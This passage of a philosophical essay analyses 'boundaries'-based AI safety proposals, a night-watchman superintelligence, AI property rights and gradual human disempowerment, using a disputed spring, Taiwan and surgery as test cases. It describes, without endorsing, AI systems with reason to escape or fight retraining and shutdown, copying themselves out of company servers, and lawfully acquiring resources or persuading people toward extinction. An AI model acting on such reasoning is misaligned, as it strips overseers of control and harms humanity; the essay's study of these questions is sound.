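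A harder case is a doctor who follows the guidelines exactly and gives treatment 2 as agreed, but the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the agreement sets the default action, the doctor took that action, so the harm is zero even though the treatment killed the patient. Beckers and his co-authors make this objection to definitions that use a default action. Richens and his co-authors answer that the question in this case is about the drug's effect, so we should compare the treatment with no treatment.

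Lakin could say the same, since leaving the patient alone is the sovereignty default and the agreement adds to it. But he would then have two defaults for one act. We need to compare the treatment with no treatment to tell whether the drug hurt the patient, and with the agreement to tell whether the doctor failed her.

Duties to rescue are a more serious problem. French law punishes people who could safely help someone in danger and don't, while most American states impose no general duty to help strangers. Lakin says that where such a duty exists, everyone "agrees" to it by living in that society. The quotation marks are his, and living in a society isn't agreement in the ordinary sense.

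If living somewhere counts as agreeing to its rules, the agreement covers bad rules as well as good ones. The US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens to help catch runaway slaves when federal officers called on them. On Lakin's account, a man living in Boston had agreed to this, so his default included helping, and refusing was a departure from it. The worker in Bruenig's example has likewise agreed to the tax that he calls aggression, and Ana has agreed to whatever water law applies in her valley. In each case, the default comes from the law and the entitlements it assigns, and individual sovereignty adds very little.

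David Hume made a related objection in the eighteenth century to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He argued that a man carried onto a ship while asleep doesn't accept the captain's authority by staying on board, since he can leave only by jumping into the sea.

Lakin could drop this part and count only explicit agreements. That would be more consistent, and a libertarian might welcome it. A legal duty to rescue would then force people to do something they haven't agreed to, and letting a child drown in a shallow pond would cause no harm by the definition. Many people would reject that verdict, though some would accept it and say that the bystander did something terrible that wasn't harm, which is roughly how *Counterfactual harm* describes its own bystander. But a baby has made no agreement with anyone, so Lakin would also have to explain why parents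 who stop feeding one have departed from the default. He would probably say that they took on the duty by having or keeping the child, but nobody explicitly made that agreement.

The premise that "Alice can't control Bob" can mean that she lacks the ability or that she lacks the right. As a claim about ability, it is often false, since slave economies relied on force for centuries. It would also become less true as AI systems got better at predicting and manipulating people, and the default would then weaken too. As a claim about rights, it is attractive and widely shared, but it is a moral starting point that no measurement of information flow could establish. Lakin seems to need the claim about rights, but he argues mostly from the claim about ability.

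### Bodies, minds and water

Much of this reversal holds for bodies. A person's fallback in a negotiation is that nobody hits, drugs or imprisons her, and that is also a reasonable default for judging whether someone has harmed her. This default doesn't depend on how she has usually fared, so it gives the right answer for a slave whose owner beats him every morning. Observers can usually check it without asking what she wants. It still rests on the judgement, which few people now dispute, that each person is entitled to her own body.

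The same default is harder to apply to minds. It covers a drug or an implant that changes someone's thoughts directly, but for influence that arrives through the senses, there is no undisturbed state to fall back on. Critch writes that beliefs and preferences pass between people, and he regards this openness as useful for human cooperation. A person whom nobody had ever influenced would have no language, so leaving a mind alone can't mean having no effect on it. Neither Critch nor Lakin says how much influence the default includes.

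Boundaries supply a baseline for external things only after someone has divided those things up. Suppose a slave and his owner produce 100 together, and the owner will beat the slave if he refuses to work, leaving him 40 worse off. With fallbacks of 0 for the owner and −40 for the slave, Nash's bargaining solution gives the owner 70. If we protect the slave's body and let him leave, both fallbacks are 0 and each gets 50. But suppose the former owner keeps all the land and can earn 40 from it alone, while the freed man has no land. The fallbacks are now 40 and 0, so the former owner gets 70 again without touching the freed man.

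Ana's water is like the land in this example. She can refuse to deal with the neighbour and go home, but whether she has water there depends on who may use the spring.

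## What changes when an AI must defend boundaries as well as respect them?

So far, the AI system at the spring has only had to avoid crossing boundaries itself. Suppose the valley's residents also put it in charge of stopping other people from crossing them. One night Ana climbs the fence with a shovel to fill in the neighbour's channel, and his guard runs to drag her away. Stopping Ana would protect the neighbour's channel, while stopping the guard would protect Ana's claim to the water. Stopping both would favour the neighbour, even though it looks impartial, because his channel would keep running. If the system stops neither, the stronger of the two decides the outcome.

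An AI that only has to respect boundaries can leave the spring alone when it doesn't know whose water it is. That may make it less useful, but it stays out of the dispute. An AI that must also defend boundaries can't abstain in the same way, because Ana and the guard are already fighting and one of them will win even if it does nothing.

An AI that defends boundaries also needs to know more about the past. A system that never uses force complies with the non-aggression principle whatever happened earlier, but one that uses force to protect people has to know who started the conflict. In the spring example, that depends on who was entitled to the water when the neighbour dug.

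### davidad's night watchman

davidad proposed an enforcer on Twitter in August 2022, a few months before he published the Open Agency Architecture. He called it a "night watchman Singleton". The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a single decision-maker at the top of the world order whom nobody can effectively challenge. davidad's would use that position only to give its citizens, who might include AI systems as well as humans, a basic level of security. Everyone could then have an AI system of their own, because the watchman would stop them from going to war. He admitted that this has a price, since everything would depend on the watchman never failing.

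He also gave the watchman a goal. Each citizen has a boundary score b, which is zero if nobody has violated her boundary and negative otherwise. She also has a resource score r, which is negative if she falls short of "baseline access to natural resources". The watchman tries to make the lowest score as high as possible:

U = min(b₁, r₁, b₂, r₂, …)

davidad took the name from libertarian political theory, but this isn't a side constraint in Nozick's sense. davidad's watchman would push the innocent person to the ground to save the ten lives, because a push lowers her score much less than death would lower theirs. Nozick called a goal of minimising violations a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it.

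In February 2023, davidad added that the watchman must be able to threaten force credibly, though perhaps it should only defend boundaries, "including those of aggressors". He didn't work through an example, but his formula could apply as follows. Suppose a man attacks a woman, and the attack would leave her with a score of −10. Holding his arms would leave him at −2, so the watchman holds them. If the only way to stop him were to shoot him, and that would leave him at −20, the watchman would let the attack continue.

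The formula doesn't require the watchman to find out who started the fight, which is an advantage. But most people think that a woman may kill a man who is trying to rape her if nothing less will stop him, even if death is the greater harm. To allow that, the watchman would have to give the aggressor's score less weight, which requires knowing who the aggressor is.

The resource score applies directly to the dispute about the spring. The spring supplies 10 units a day, which can't cover both the 8 that Ana's crop needs and the 6 that the neighbour's needs. If baseline access means enough for one's crop, the watchman gives Ana 6 units and the neighbour 4, so that each falls 2 short. If it means an equal share, each gets 5. If it means the 3 units that a person needs to live on, the neighbour may take 6 and leave Ana with 4, and both scores are zero. davidad's watchman therefore does have a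 theory of natural resources, but someone still has to choose the baseline amount.

### Taiwan and other disputed borders

Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) describes a watchman in much more detail. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Neyman, who works on AI alignment, learned of davidad's version only after writing his own. He imagines the United States and China racing towards superintelligence in a world where researchers have basically solved alignment but war is still possible. The powers would agree to build one superhuman system with the narrow job of keeping the peace.

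Neyman models his watchman on Nozick's minimal state, including its monopoly on force. The watchman would protect countries from one another and leave one-off murders to national governments. It would prevent invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences that might overpower it.

In his simplest example, Russia prepares to invade Poland. The watchman tells the Russians that they will fail, and if they persist, it destroys their weapons without injuring anyone. This is close to davidad's idea of defending even aggressors' boundaries, provided that a country's tanks don't count as inside its boundary. Identifying the aggressor is easy here because hardly anyone disputes the border.

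The Gulf in 1990 would have been a harder case for an AI watchman. Iraq invaded and annexed Kuwait in August, and a coalition led by the United States attacked in January 1991 to drive the Iraqis out. If someone had switched on the watchman between the annexation and the attack, with orders to protect the territory each country then held, it would have stopped the coalition. To let the coalition through, it would have needed a rule about how far back to look, and other countries would have asked it to apply the same rule to older conquests.

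Taiwan is a clear example of the entitlement problem. China's government regards the island as part of China, but Taiwan has governed itself since 1949. Sending Chinese troops there would be an internal matter under Beijing's account of the boundary and an invasion under Taipei's. Neyman thinks that ideally China would not invade, but that to get China to join, the designers might have to write in an exception for Taiwan, which he would find sad.

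The exception could leave Taiwan worse off than it would be with no watchman, a possibility Neyman doesn't discuss. Today, other countries might help defend the island. A watchman that prevents countries from attacking one another might also prevent them from attacking the Chinese fleet, unless the exception covered those countries too. Neyman considers having American and Chinese watchmen oversee each other, but notes that the Chinese one might then try to stop the American one from protecting Taiwan. He leaves open who would settle that dispute.

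A commenter on Neyman's post thinks questions like these are fatal, because the many versions of night-watchman libertarianism all run into trouble when people try to define "initiating violence" rigorously. Is trespassing or squatting violence? What if Beijing sends police officers to Taiwan to arrest people? What if a state begins a genocide against a regional ethnic group, and the group tries to secede? The commenter concludes that nobody can describe international politics in simple rules without loopholes.

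That conclusion is too strong as an objection to Neyman, because courts apply ambiguous rules every day and he expects the watchman to need some similar procedure. But that procedure has to decide the cases the rules leave unresolved.

### A bargain weighted by power

Neyman suggests several procedures. A group of people could rule on unclear cases, perhaps with help from AI systems. The watchman could simulate a chosen panel and follow whatever agreement its members would reach. Or it could follow the terms that the world powers would reach in a fair bargain, weighted by their power, though he says this needs to be specified better.

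The last procedure would give Taiwan very little say over its own future. It also needs a date at which to measure each country's power. Once a watchman prevents all wars, armies matter much less, so a country's power depends mostly on its wealth and technology. If the watchman uses each country's power from before it began preventing wars, it preserves the results of the last arms race. If it uses current power, a country that has disarmed in good faith loses nothing, but one that has grown rich gains a larger say over what counts as aggression. Either way, the strong have more influence over where the boundaries lie, as they did in Buchanan's contract between the raider and the farmer.

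Neyman is optimistic about compromise partly because the American states reached one when they wrote their constitution. They disagreed about the slave trade, among other things, but nearly any compromise was better for them than no union. Their compromise kept Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808. The people on the slave ships had no part in the bargain, and it was not obviously better for them than no union.

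Neyman's watchman would also forbid extortion and other underhanded negotiating. In his example, the United States threatens that Americans will draw many pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Drawing the pictures crosses no border and is legal in America, so the watchman can't recognise the extortion by looking for a threat to violate rights. It could instead check whether the Americans would have any reason to draw them if there were no deal to sign. A threatened tariff is harder to classify, because it hurts the other country but may also protect an American industry.

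Another commenter objects that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, since they use leverage over the other side. Refusing to buy someone's oil surely differs from inventing a new way to hurt him. But to tell the two apart, the watchman has to work out what each side would have done without the negotiation, so a ban on extortion needs its own baseline.

### Who may claim a galaxy?

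The watchman would also block early claims to space. Neyman imagines that in 1700 England gave Canada to the other major powers in exchange for all of the Milky Way except Earth. He thinks people should now regard such a treaty as illegitimate, because the powers of 1700 didn't speak for present and future people and didn't realise how much they were giving away. So if Singapore traded natural resources or money for a large part of the reachable universe and sent out probes to colonise it, the watchman should stop the probes.

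These are good reasons, but they also count against the other half of the treaty. The powers of 1700 didn't speak for the peoples who lived in Canada, and a lot of land on Earth changed hands through such agreements. A watchman that rejected Singapore's title for these reasons but protected every existing title on Earth would need to explain why it treated them differently.

Blocking the probes is also hard to reconcile with a minimal state. If nobody has any claim to a distant galaxy, Singapore attacks nobody by sending probes there, and the watchman is the first to use force when it intercepts them. To count the interception as defence, Neyman has to hold that other people already have some claim to the galaxy, perhaps a claim to a say in who gets it.

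Nozick's principle of just acquisition should apply here, since it covers how unowned things come to have owners, but the idea of mixing one's labour with things doesn't make clear how much one comes to own. Nozick himself showed this by asking whether a private astronaut who clears a place on Mars would own that plot, the whole planet or the whole uninhabited universe. His proviso that nobody may end up worse off doesn't resolve the question, because the result depends on what the claim is compared with. Singapore's claim leaves others no worse off than if nobody ever reached the galaxy, but it may leave Kenyans' descendants much worse off than if Kenyans had arrived two centuries later.

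A third commenter on Neyman's post connects the problem to bargaining. Countries now negotiate knowing that they can go to war as a last resort, so if the watchman bans war, a lot depends on what replaces it as the fallback. The commenter thinks it is probably reasonable to let each party on Earth fall back on whatever it would have under present property rights without war. A similar fallback seems hard to specify for unclaimed resources, such as those in space. A major power might also object to any fallback that left it worse off than it expected to be without a watchman. The designers might then have to start by settling questions that Neyman hoped to leave to wiser people later.

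This comment identifies the main gap in the proposal. Existing law only partly fills it, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space but contains no formula for dividing space up. If the watchman simply lets people use their present property in peace, whoever owns the best rockets will get to the asteroids first. A baseline of existing holdings on Earth would then largely determine who gets space as well.

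Those holdings may not last. A reader replying to *On Owning Galaxies* argues that their survival is one of many possible scenarios, because AI systems may follow the specifications companies write for them instead of redistributing all wealth in humanity's interests.

### AI systems as property holders

Machines will probably reach the asteroids before people do, so it matters whether a machine can own an asteroid. The law professor Peter Salib, with Simon Goldstein, proposes giving sufficiently capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who unreasonably interferes with them. Salib explains the proposal in Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025).

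This argument concerns human safety and doesn't depend on whether AI systems deserve anything. At present an AI system is its company's property. If its goals differ from the company's, the company will retrain it or turn it off, and the law will back the company. The AI system therefore has a reason to escape or fight. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, though both would do better if neither attacked.

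Filan asks whether the peaceful outcome would be something like letting the AI system do what it wants with Jupiter while humans keep the Earth. Salib agrees that in the simplest version the two sides could divide up what there is. But they can't secure this with a contract not to destroy each other, because no court would survive to enforce it. Salib instead proposes small, ordinary contracts, in which humans might, for instance, sell an AI system computing time and it might cure a kind of cancer in return. Each trade makes both sides better off, and they can trade again the next day, so both would lose all the later trades if they went to war. He says the simple model applies only to AI systems strong enough to be dangerous but not so strong that they could win a war with few losses.

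This gives both sides a reason to accept some division, but it doesn't determine which one. Humans and AI systems could share the solar system equally, or one side could take nine tenths, and either arrangement might be better for both than war. The fallback in Salib's model is what each side would get by fighting, so a stronger AI system could demand more of Jupiter, and perhaps some of the Earth.

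In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AI systems that owned property would hesitate to rob humans because they would fear being robbed next. His argument doesn't rely on humans having anything to trade. He expects human labour to become obsolete eventually and thinks people could live off what they own. By his estimate, private and state property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion, and the other 49 states could amend the constitution and take it. He thinks the biggest reason they don't is that nobody's property would then be safe. Property is what game theorists call a focal point, an arrangement that people follow because they expect everyone else to follow it.

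In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Filan objects that AI systems could take property only from those who no longer produce anything. Assadi replies that an AI system that is useful today will be obsolete once better ones arrive, so it has a reason to oppose a rule that lets others take property from the unproductive. This reply assumes that progress continues and that no group of AI systems can coordinate well enough to exempt itself. Assadi accepts that stronger groups have sometimes gained by taking everything, most clearly in the British colonisation of Tasmania, where the two sides shared no legal system.

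Assadi's argument supports a status-quo baseline without claiming that existing holdings are just. It requires only that everyone can see who holds what. It is therefore much less useful for things that nobody holds yet, since taking an unowned moon doesn't make any owner fear for her property.

How an AI system becomes an owner also matters. Assadi would limit property rights to AI systems with fairly consistent goals that persist across contexts. People could still own land and companies but could no longer own these systems, just as they can no longer own slaves. Granting these rights therefore changes the status quo that they are then supposed to protect.

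A watchman would face this problem as soon as an AI system copied itself out of its company's computers and asked for protection. If the watchman defends existing property rights, the system counts as stolen property and the watchman has to return it, as officers once returned runaway slaves. If the system is one of the citizens in davidad's proposal, the company was holding it captive. The watchman can't settle this by measuring the system's boundary, because both sides may agree on where it is.

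Whether an AI can hold property would also affect claims to space. Under a rule that the first to work an asteroid owns it, an asteroid first worked by a mining robot would belong to the robot's company if the robot is a tool, but to the robot if it can hold property. Dividing space into equal shares would raise a different problem, because an AI system that made a million copies of itself could claim a million shares. Neither Nozick's theory nor the boundary proposals include a rule for how many claimants the copies would count as.

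People may want to take back property that AI systems have acquired. A reader of *Beyond Control*, an essay on AI rights, asks whether humans wouldn't just pass a law to confiscate AI systems' wealth. Another reader recalls that in Salib and Goldstein's model, confiscation would be self-defeating after about 1,661 rounds of trade because humans would be gaining so much by then. A watchman could protect the AI systems from the first round onward, but it would have to decide whether a tax on their wages was confiscation. This is the same dispute as Bruenig's argument with the worker, except that the watchman is ready to use force against the tax collector.

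### The surgeon and the guard

davidad's surgeon is mostly a problem for an enforcer. An AI system that only refrains doesn't have to judge the operation unless it is holding the scalpel. A guardian sees a man cutting open an unconscious woman and has to decide immediately whether to stop him. If it lacks the "boundary protocols" that davidad hopes for, it stops the operation and leaves her with the tumour. It can't ask her, because she is under anaesthetic.

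A protocol for surgery would presumably record who may cut, where, for what purpose and until when, and would let the patient withdraw consent beforehand. Hospital consent forms already do something similar. A guardian could check the form and the surgeon's identity without knowing why the patient wants the operation or whether it is good for her. Consent therefore preserves part of the original appeal of boundaries, because the guardian needs to know only one of the patient's decisions and doesn't need a model of all her values.

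A powerful guardian might predict her answer instead of using the form. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin remarks that other agents are sovereign from your perspective only to the extent that you lack information about their internal state. If you could scan a person's brain and simulate it, he thinks, the idea of her boundary would no longer make sense. But most patients would be outraged if a surgeon operated because a computer had correctly predicted that they would agree. Doctors do rely on presumed consent when someone arrives unconscious after a car crash, so a protocol would need to specify when a prediction can replace an answer. Neyman's simulated panel raises the same issue for whole countries.

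The watchman might not need an entitlement theory if it could settle every disputed crossing by asking whether the right person had agreed. For the tumour, that person is obviously the patient, but people disagree about how far her authority goes. A commenter on davidad's dialogue asks whether euthanasia would always count as a violation if the body's boundary is based on the continuation of life. Some countries let a patient consent to euthanasia and others treat it as a crime, so the watchman has to take a side.

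Outside the body, the dispute is usually about whose consent counts. The neighbour consents to the channel, but Ana doesn't. Beijing might consent to Chinese police in Taipei, but the government in Taipei would not. A company can consent to the retraining of an AI system that would refuse if asked. In each case, the watchman can accurately record who consents and who refuses, but it cannot determine from that record whose answer counts.

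Whether consent is valid also depends on the alternative. The patient agrees to the operation because she will otherwise die, and her consent is still valid. Suppose instead that the surgeon has secretly poisoned her and offers the antidote in return for a kidney. She again consents to avoid dying, but the guardian should stop him because she would have been healthy without him.

If someone else poisoned her, she would have died without the surgeon, so his demand for a kidney looks like an offer of help. But if he already has a duty to treat her, the demand is a threat. A protocol that checked only for her signature would accept all three bargains. To tell them apart, it would need both a baseline and an account of what the surgeon owes her.

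The same holds for a sale of water. After the neighbour's channel has dried out her field for two years, Ana signs away her claim to the spring for a small sum because she needs the money. If the neighbour was entitled to dig the channel, this is an ordinary sale, and the watchman should stop Ana when she comes back over the fence with her shovel. If he wasn't, he got her signature much as the poisoner got the kidney, and the watchman should stop the neighbour's guard instead.

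## Is a minimal safety target narrow enough to avoid these disputes?

A supporter of boundaries could admit that nobody knows whether the watchman should stop Ana or the guard, and reply that humanity survives either way. Libertarians use the non-aggression principle to judge taxes, leases, land titles and whole governments, while boundary researchers mainly want to prevent a catastrophe. If an AI system gives the spring to the wrong farmer, Ana suffers an injustice that a court can correct next year by returning the water, whereas extinction is irreversible.

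Lakin makes the case for a minimal target in *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality*, which davidad endorsed. "MVP" stands for minimum viable product, the simplest version of something that works. Ideally the first very powerful AI system would act on all human values, but that seems really hard, so designers could first remove the risk of extinction and work out the rest later. *Safety first* repeats davidad's analogy that keeping sound below 80 decibels protects your hearing without your having to understand music. A composer and a critic can both accept that limit even if they disagree about every piece in a concert.

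The reply also works only if people who disagree about entitlements agree that mass killing is wrong. davidad doesn't put it this way, but the claim looks plausible. People with rival theories about who owns the spring can all agree that the AI system mustn't kill both farmers, because none of those theories includes a right to kill.

A rule that depends on an entitlement theory or a baseline can still settle a particular case if every serious candidate leads to the same verdict. The dependence is a problem when the candidates disagree and the rule doesn't specify which one to use. Boundary proposals could therefore fail in the case of Ana's spring and still work wherever human survival is at stake.

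### How much agreement the hypothesis needs

The deontic sufficiency hypothesis makes this reply precise enough to examine. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad asks for a list of prohibitions, each scored at zero or below, that is sufficient for safety and feasible to satisfy.

The first condition requires a list long enough that every likely route to catastrophe pushes some score well below zero. Otherwise, an AI system could cause a catastrophe without pushing any score that low. The second condition requires that a realistic plan can satisfy the whole list at once. These requirements conflict. For example, designers could add "every farmer has enough water for her crop", but the spring can't supply both crops, so no division of the water would satisfy the longer list.

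davidad gives the name Q to the property he hopes to find between humanity's idealised values and a bare ban on killing everyone. Suppose that people hold several theories of entitlement and Q isn't to take sides among them. Q can't exclude any future that one of those theories would call just. It must also exclude every likely future that ends in catastrophe. Both are possible only if no serious theory would call such a future just. Agreement that killing everyone is wrong is therefore not enough. The theories must also condemn the routes to catastrophe on which nobody kills anyone.

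The philosopher William D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024) that an AI system can follow respectable moral rules and still be dangerous. Many deontologists, whose moral theories are based on duties and prohibitions, hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting her. Anyone who is born will feel both pain and pleasure, so by that rule having a child is wrong unless the pleasure is dramatically greater. An AI system that followed the rule might not kill anybody, but it could try to persuade people to stop having children. It might need to convince only a small group of leaders who could bring the others along.

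Boundary researchers don't condemn having children, but davidad's scores are lopsided in a similar way. They fall below zero when something bad happens and never rise above it when something good does. A world without people contains no violations against people, so if an AI system talked humanity into dying out over a century, every score for violence could remain at zero. D'Alessandro doesn't discuss these scores, but his example suggests that the list needs something about persuasion too.

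davidad deals with persuasion partly through a baseline. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), he proposes penalising any plan for moving the world away from the course it would take if no powerful AI system acted. He saw that this alone would reward a system for controlling people to keep them on the predicted course, much as the agent took the sushi off the belt. His remedy is a world model that treats human decisions as highly uncertain. The system then limits the worst possible deviation most effectively by leaving people alone.

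A commenter on that post asks how davidad would measure the deviation, since any useful plan will have countless side effects on people's lives. The commenter also doubts that anyone can formally rule out "memetic warfare", meaning messages that drive people effectively insane, without first specifying human values. Someone replies that the boxed system would argue only that its plan meets the specification, and that people would argue about values earlier, with the help of AI systems no smarter than themselves. The person replying concedes that someone could still misuse the system by giving it a detailed model of how human brains respond to language.

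### Violence and engineered pandemics

Suppose an AI system designs a deadly virus and releases it in Ana's valley. We can compare her health afterwards with her health last year, with the health she would have had without the system, or with the health she ought to have. The release crosses her boundary on every comparison. It does so whoever owns the land, because the virus enters her body. The dependence on a baseline is therefore harmless in this case, and davidad has good reason to expect his prohibitions to cover violence and pandemics.

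Prevention is less straightforward. According to a footnote to the 2022 post, designers would score only the effects of the system's own actions for a fixed period after deployment, while it builds planetary-scale infrastructure. After that, the scores presumably include what other people do, so the system has to prevent their attacks as well. D'Alessandro mentions hobbyists who engineer deadly viruses in their garages. Such a hobbyist has crossed nobody's boundary until a virus escapes, but a system that must keep everyone's score near zero has to decide how much danger justifies forcing its way into his garage.

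D'Alessandro points out that a ban on every act with some chance of serious harm would forbid nearly everything, and that any higher threshold is arbitrary. A threshold for each act can also miss the total risk. If 1,000 hobbyists each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of releasing a plague this year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63 per cent. The hypothesis partly avoids this problem because its first condition concerns the overall probability of safety. Few people think that owning property entitles someone to endanger millions of lives, but people disagree about how much risk to tolerate, which would be a problem for any safety rule.

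### Water, food and air

An AI system that took all the water in the valley could kill Ana without touching her. davidad's separate list of constructive goals is supposed to prevent this, so the first condition depends on those goals rather than on boundaries for deaths of this kind. He has described the minimum in at least three ways. *A list of core AI safety problems* mentions supplying clean water as a limited task. The night watchman's formula uses "baseline access to natural resources". In a reply under the 2022 post, he suggests that everyone should have enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living.

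The spring example shows that these distributive baselines differ. The amounts in the table are illustrative and based on the assumption that a person needs 3 units a day to live.

| Minimum | What it gives Ana | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean water | 3 units | Everyone has a claim to survive |
| Baseline access to natural resources | Whatever share the designers choose, perhaps 5 units | Some theory of who may use resources |
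| Previous standard of living | The 8 units her crop needs, or the income she got from it | People's earlier holdings are an acceptable starting point |

The lowest minimum causes little disagreement while water is plentiful. Ana and her neighbour need 6 of the spring's 10 units between them to survive, which leaves 4 for them to dispute under their theories of ownership. Only someone who thinks the first taker may keep everything, however many people die, has to reject this minimum.

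Some libertarian principles seem to allow catastrophes, and the boundary proposals are closely related to libertarian ethics. D'Alessandro considers a libertarian deontology centred on self-ownership and on duties not to use, subjugate or interfere with people without their consent. It may avoid the argument against having children, since creating a person doesn't obviously involve using her. But he also mentions the familiar worry about monopolists who acquire all of a scarce and vital resource. Many libertarians would limit property rights in such cases. He finds it unclear which principle would prevent catastrophes while still protecting a robust right of self-ownership.

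He has also told boundary researchers about the connection and encouraged them to read the philosophical literature since Nozick before reinventing it. davidad answered that his phrase "night watchman" certainly comes from Nozick, but he did not acknowledge the worry about safety in that answer.

Nozick's own theory restricts some monopolists. He held that nobody may take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and that the same limit applies to an owner whose water hole is the only one that hasn't dried up. But he thought a researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it except on his own terms, because he hasn't deprived anyone of anything they would otherwise have had. If an AI system invented the only cure for a natural plague, Nozick's reasoning would apparently let it withhold the cure while most of humanity died. A goal of clean water wouldn't prevent this,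 and davidad's definition doesn't count withholding a cure as a violation.

Scarcity also revives the spring dispute and makes it worse. If a drought cuts the flow to 4 units, the two farmers can't both have the 3 they need, and dividing the water in any way requires taking a side. A powerful AI system could perhaps bring water from elsewhere, so the second condition may still be feasible. Someone would have to provide that water, but disagreement about who pays for it is much less dangerous than a fight over drinking water.

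The third minimum in the table is a status-quo baseline. On a plantation, it would guarantee the owner his mansion and a slave his hut. davidad offers it only as an example. Economic growth would make it easier to guarantee. If AI systems made the economy ten times larger, a tenth of the new output would cover everyone's old income. But growth wouldn't add water to Ana's spring, and an income wouldn't replace the farm if she wants to keep farming.

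Air follows the same pattern. Everyone would condemn an AI system whose factories make the atmosphere unbreathable. If the factories warm the climate by one degree, the verdict may depend on whether we compare the result with today's climate or the climate before people burned coal. A bare guarantee of survival therefore depends on entitlements, but this is mostly harmless when there is enough for everyone. The dependence becomes harmful when scarcity is severe or the guarantee is more generous.

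### Losing power without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without any AI system seizing power. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people. Workers receive about 60 per cent of US output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of it. If AI systems replace workers, people have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to produce what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to voters. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't.

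In the milder version, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people remain wealthy but lose their influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues stress that this drift can occur even while every AI system follows its own specification. Nora Ammann, davidad's successor at Safeguarded AI, is a co-author.

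Many of the steps could be consensual and lawful, though the paper doesn't claim that all of them would be. Suppose companies run by AI systems start buying water rights in Ana's valley at the market price. Each year, willing owners sell 5 per cent of the water that people still hold. After 45 years, people hold about a tenth of it. Every seller was content with the price, but people born since the sales began never sold anything and now rent their water rights. An egalitarian would have objected long before then. Under Nozick's theory, each sale was a just transfer, so the result is just too, unless it breaches his condition about leaving others worse off.

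In a footnote, D'Alessandro extends the idea to an AI system that thinks procreation is wrong. The system might seek a permissible way to acquire a large share of the resources that civilisation needs, then refuse to sell them to people at affordable prices, so that having children became unattractive. That could lead to extinction without any theft or killing. This is a serious problem for the claim that entitlement theories agree in extreme cases, because if each transfer is assessed separately, none may count as wrong until very late.

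In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates the two kinds of danger more clearly than the boundary researchers do. ("Clippy" is a nickname for an imaginary AI system that turns everything into paperclips.) He treats boundaries as part of the liberal norms that let agents with different values live together. One danger is that AI systems will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments. Liberal norms clearly prohibit this and permit people to defend themselves. The other danger is that AI systems will gain power by other means and fill the future with things people find worthless. Liberal norms provide much less guidance about this.

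He illustrates the second worry with an imaginary sect of humans who like paperclips. They obey the law, cooperate with everyone and spend their own money on paperclips. Because they are cleverer and better organised than other people, they gradually acquire most of the world's wealth and influence through fair and fully informed trade. Everyone else keeps a secure and ample place to live, but most of the future's resources become paperclips.

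Carlsmith thinks that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be a catastrophic waste, but very different from murder. He doesn't regard distant galaxies as ours, and compares the contest for them to two countries racing to settle empty land. He acknowledges that his account doesn't supply the missing theory of entitlement. He asks when something becomes someone's, whether wild animals have rights to their territory, and whether a government may tax rich paperclip-lovers to help poor people who prefer staples. He also denies that liberalism is a fully neutral arbiter.

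Whether the paperclip future refutes the deontic sufficiency hypothesis depends on what existential safety means. If it means that people don't die, the paperclip future is safe. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes davidad describing a core safety property that would imply at least "nonfatality", which fits this reading. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if living standards never fall. By their definition, every score for violence and hunger could stay at zero during the catastrophe, so the first condition would fail.

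davidad's constructive goals do help with absolute disempowerment, since people with guaranteed food and water won't starve when AI systems outbid them. But those people would depend on whoever supplies the guarantee. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about governments: if the state hands out the wealth that AI systems produce, people become more dependent on a state that no longer needs them.

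davidad could also reply that gradual disempowerment is a problem for later. He presents his plan as a way to get through the most dangerous period, and expects people to need something more ambitious in the long run. According to an explanation quoted in *Safety first*, he hopes to find requirements that ensure safety for a few weeks, and relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. But his 2022 post suggests that the founders might set the plan's time limit at some number of decades, which is long enough for the companies in Ana's valley to buy most of the water.

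Another defence is that the hypothesis requires only that safety be highly probable, so one imaginable failure doesn't refute it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios and observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If interruptions are likely, these scenarios count less against the hypothesis. I would still not rely on interruptions, since a safety plan for powerful AI has to work if progress continues.

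One online critic of davidad's plan imagines an AI system that automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops. A defender of membranes answered that if the system had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. This is a reasonable answer where there is a promise, but the companies in the valley promised only to pay the purchase price, which they did.

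Designers could add a score for human influence, but they would need to know how much influence is normal. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the AI share of economic output and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They admit that for many such systems we lack an external reference point. If designers required workers to keep 60 per cent of output, they would forbid a future in which people live comfortably off machines they own. If they required only that people keep the vote, they would allow most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Dependence on a baseline is harmful here because the choice between reasonable baselines determines whether a catastrophe counts as having happened at all.

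### Steve and the heretics

An AI system could hurt Steve as Bob did, through the suffering of minds that Steve would care about. If it tortured Steve's actual daughter, that would violate her own boundary on any theory, and the dependence would be harmless. If it created a new mind to torture, whether it violated a boundary would depend on whether that mind counts. If it used only ordinary arguments to persuade the daughter never to speak to Steve again, it might not violate anyone's boundary.

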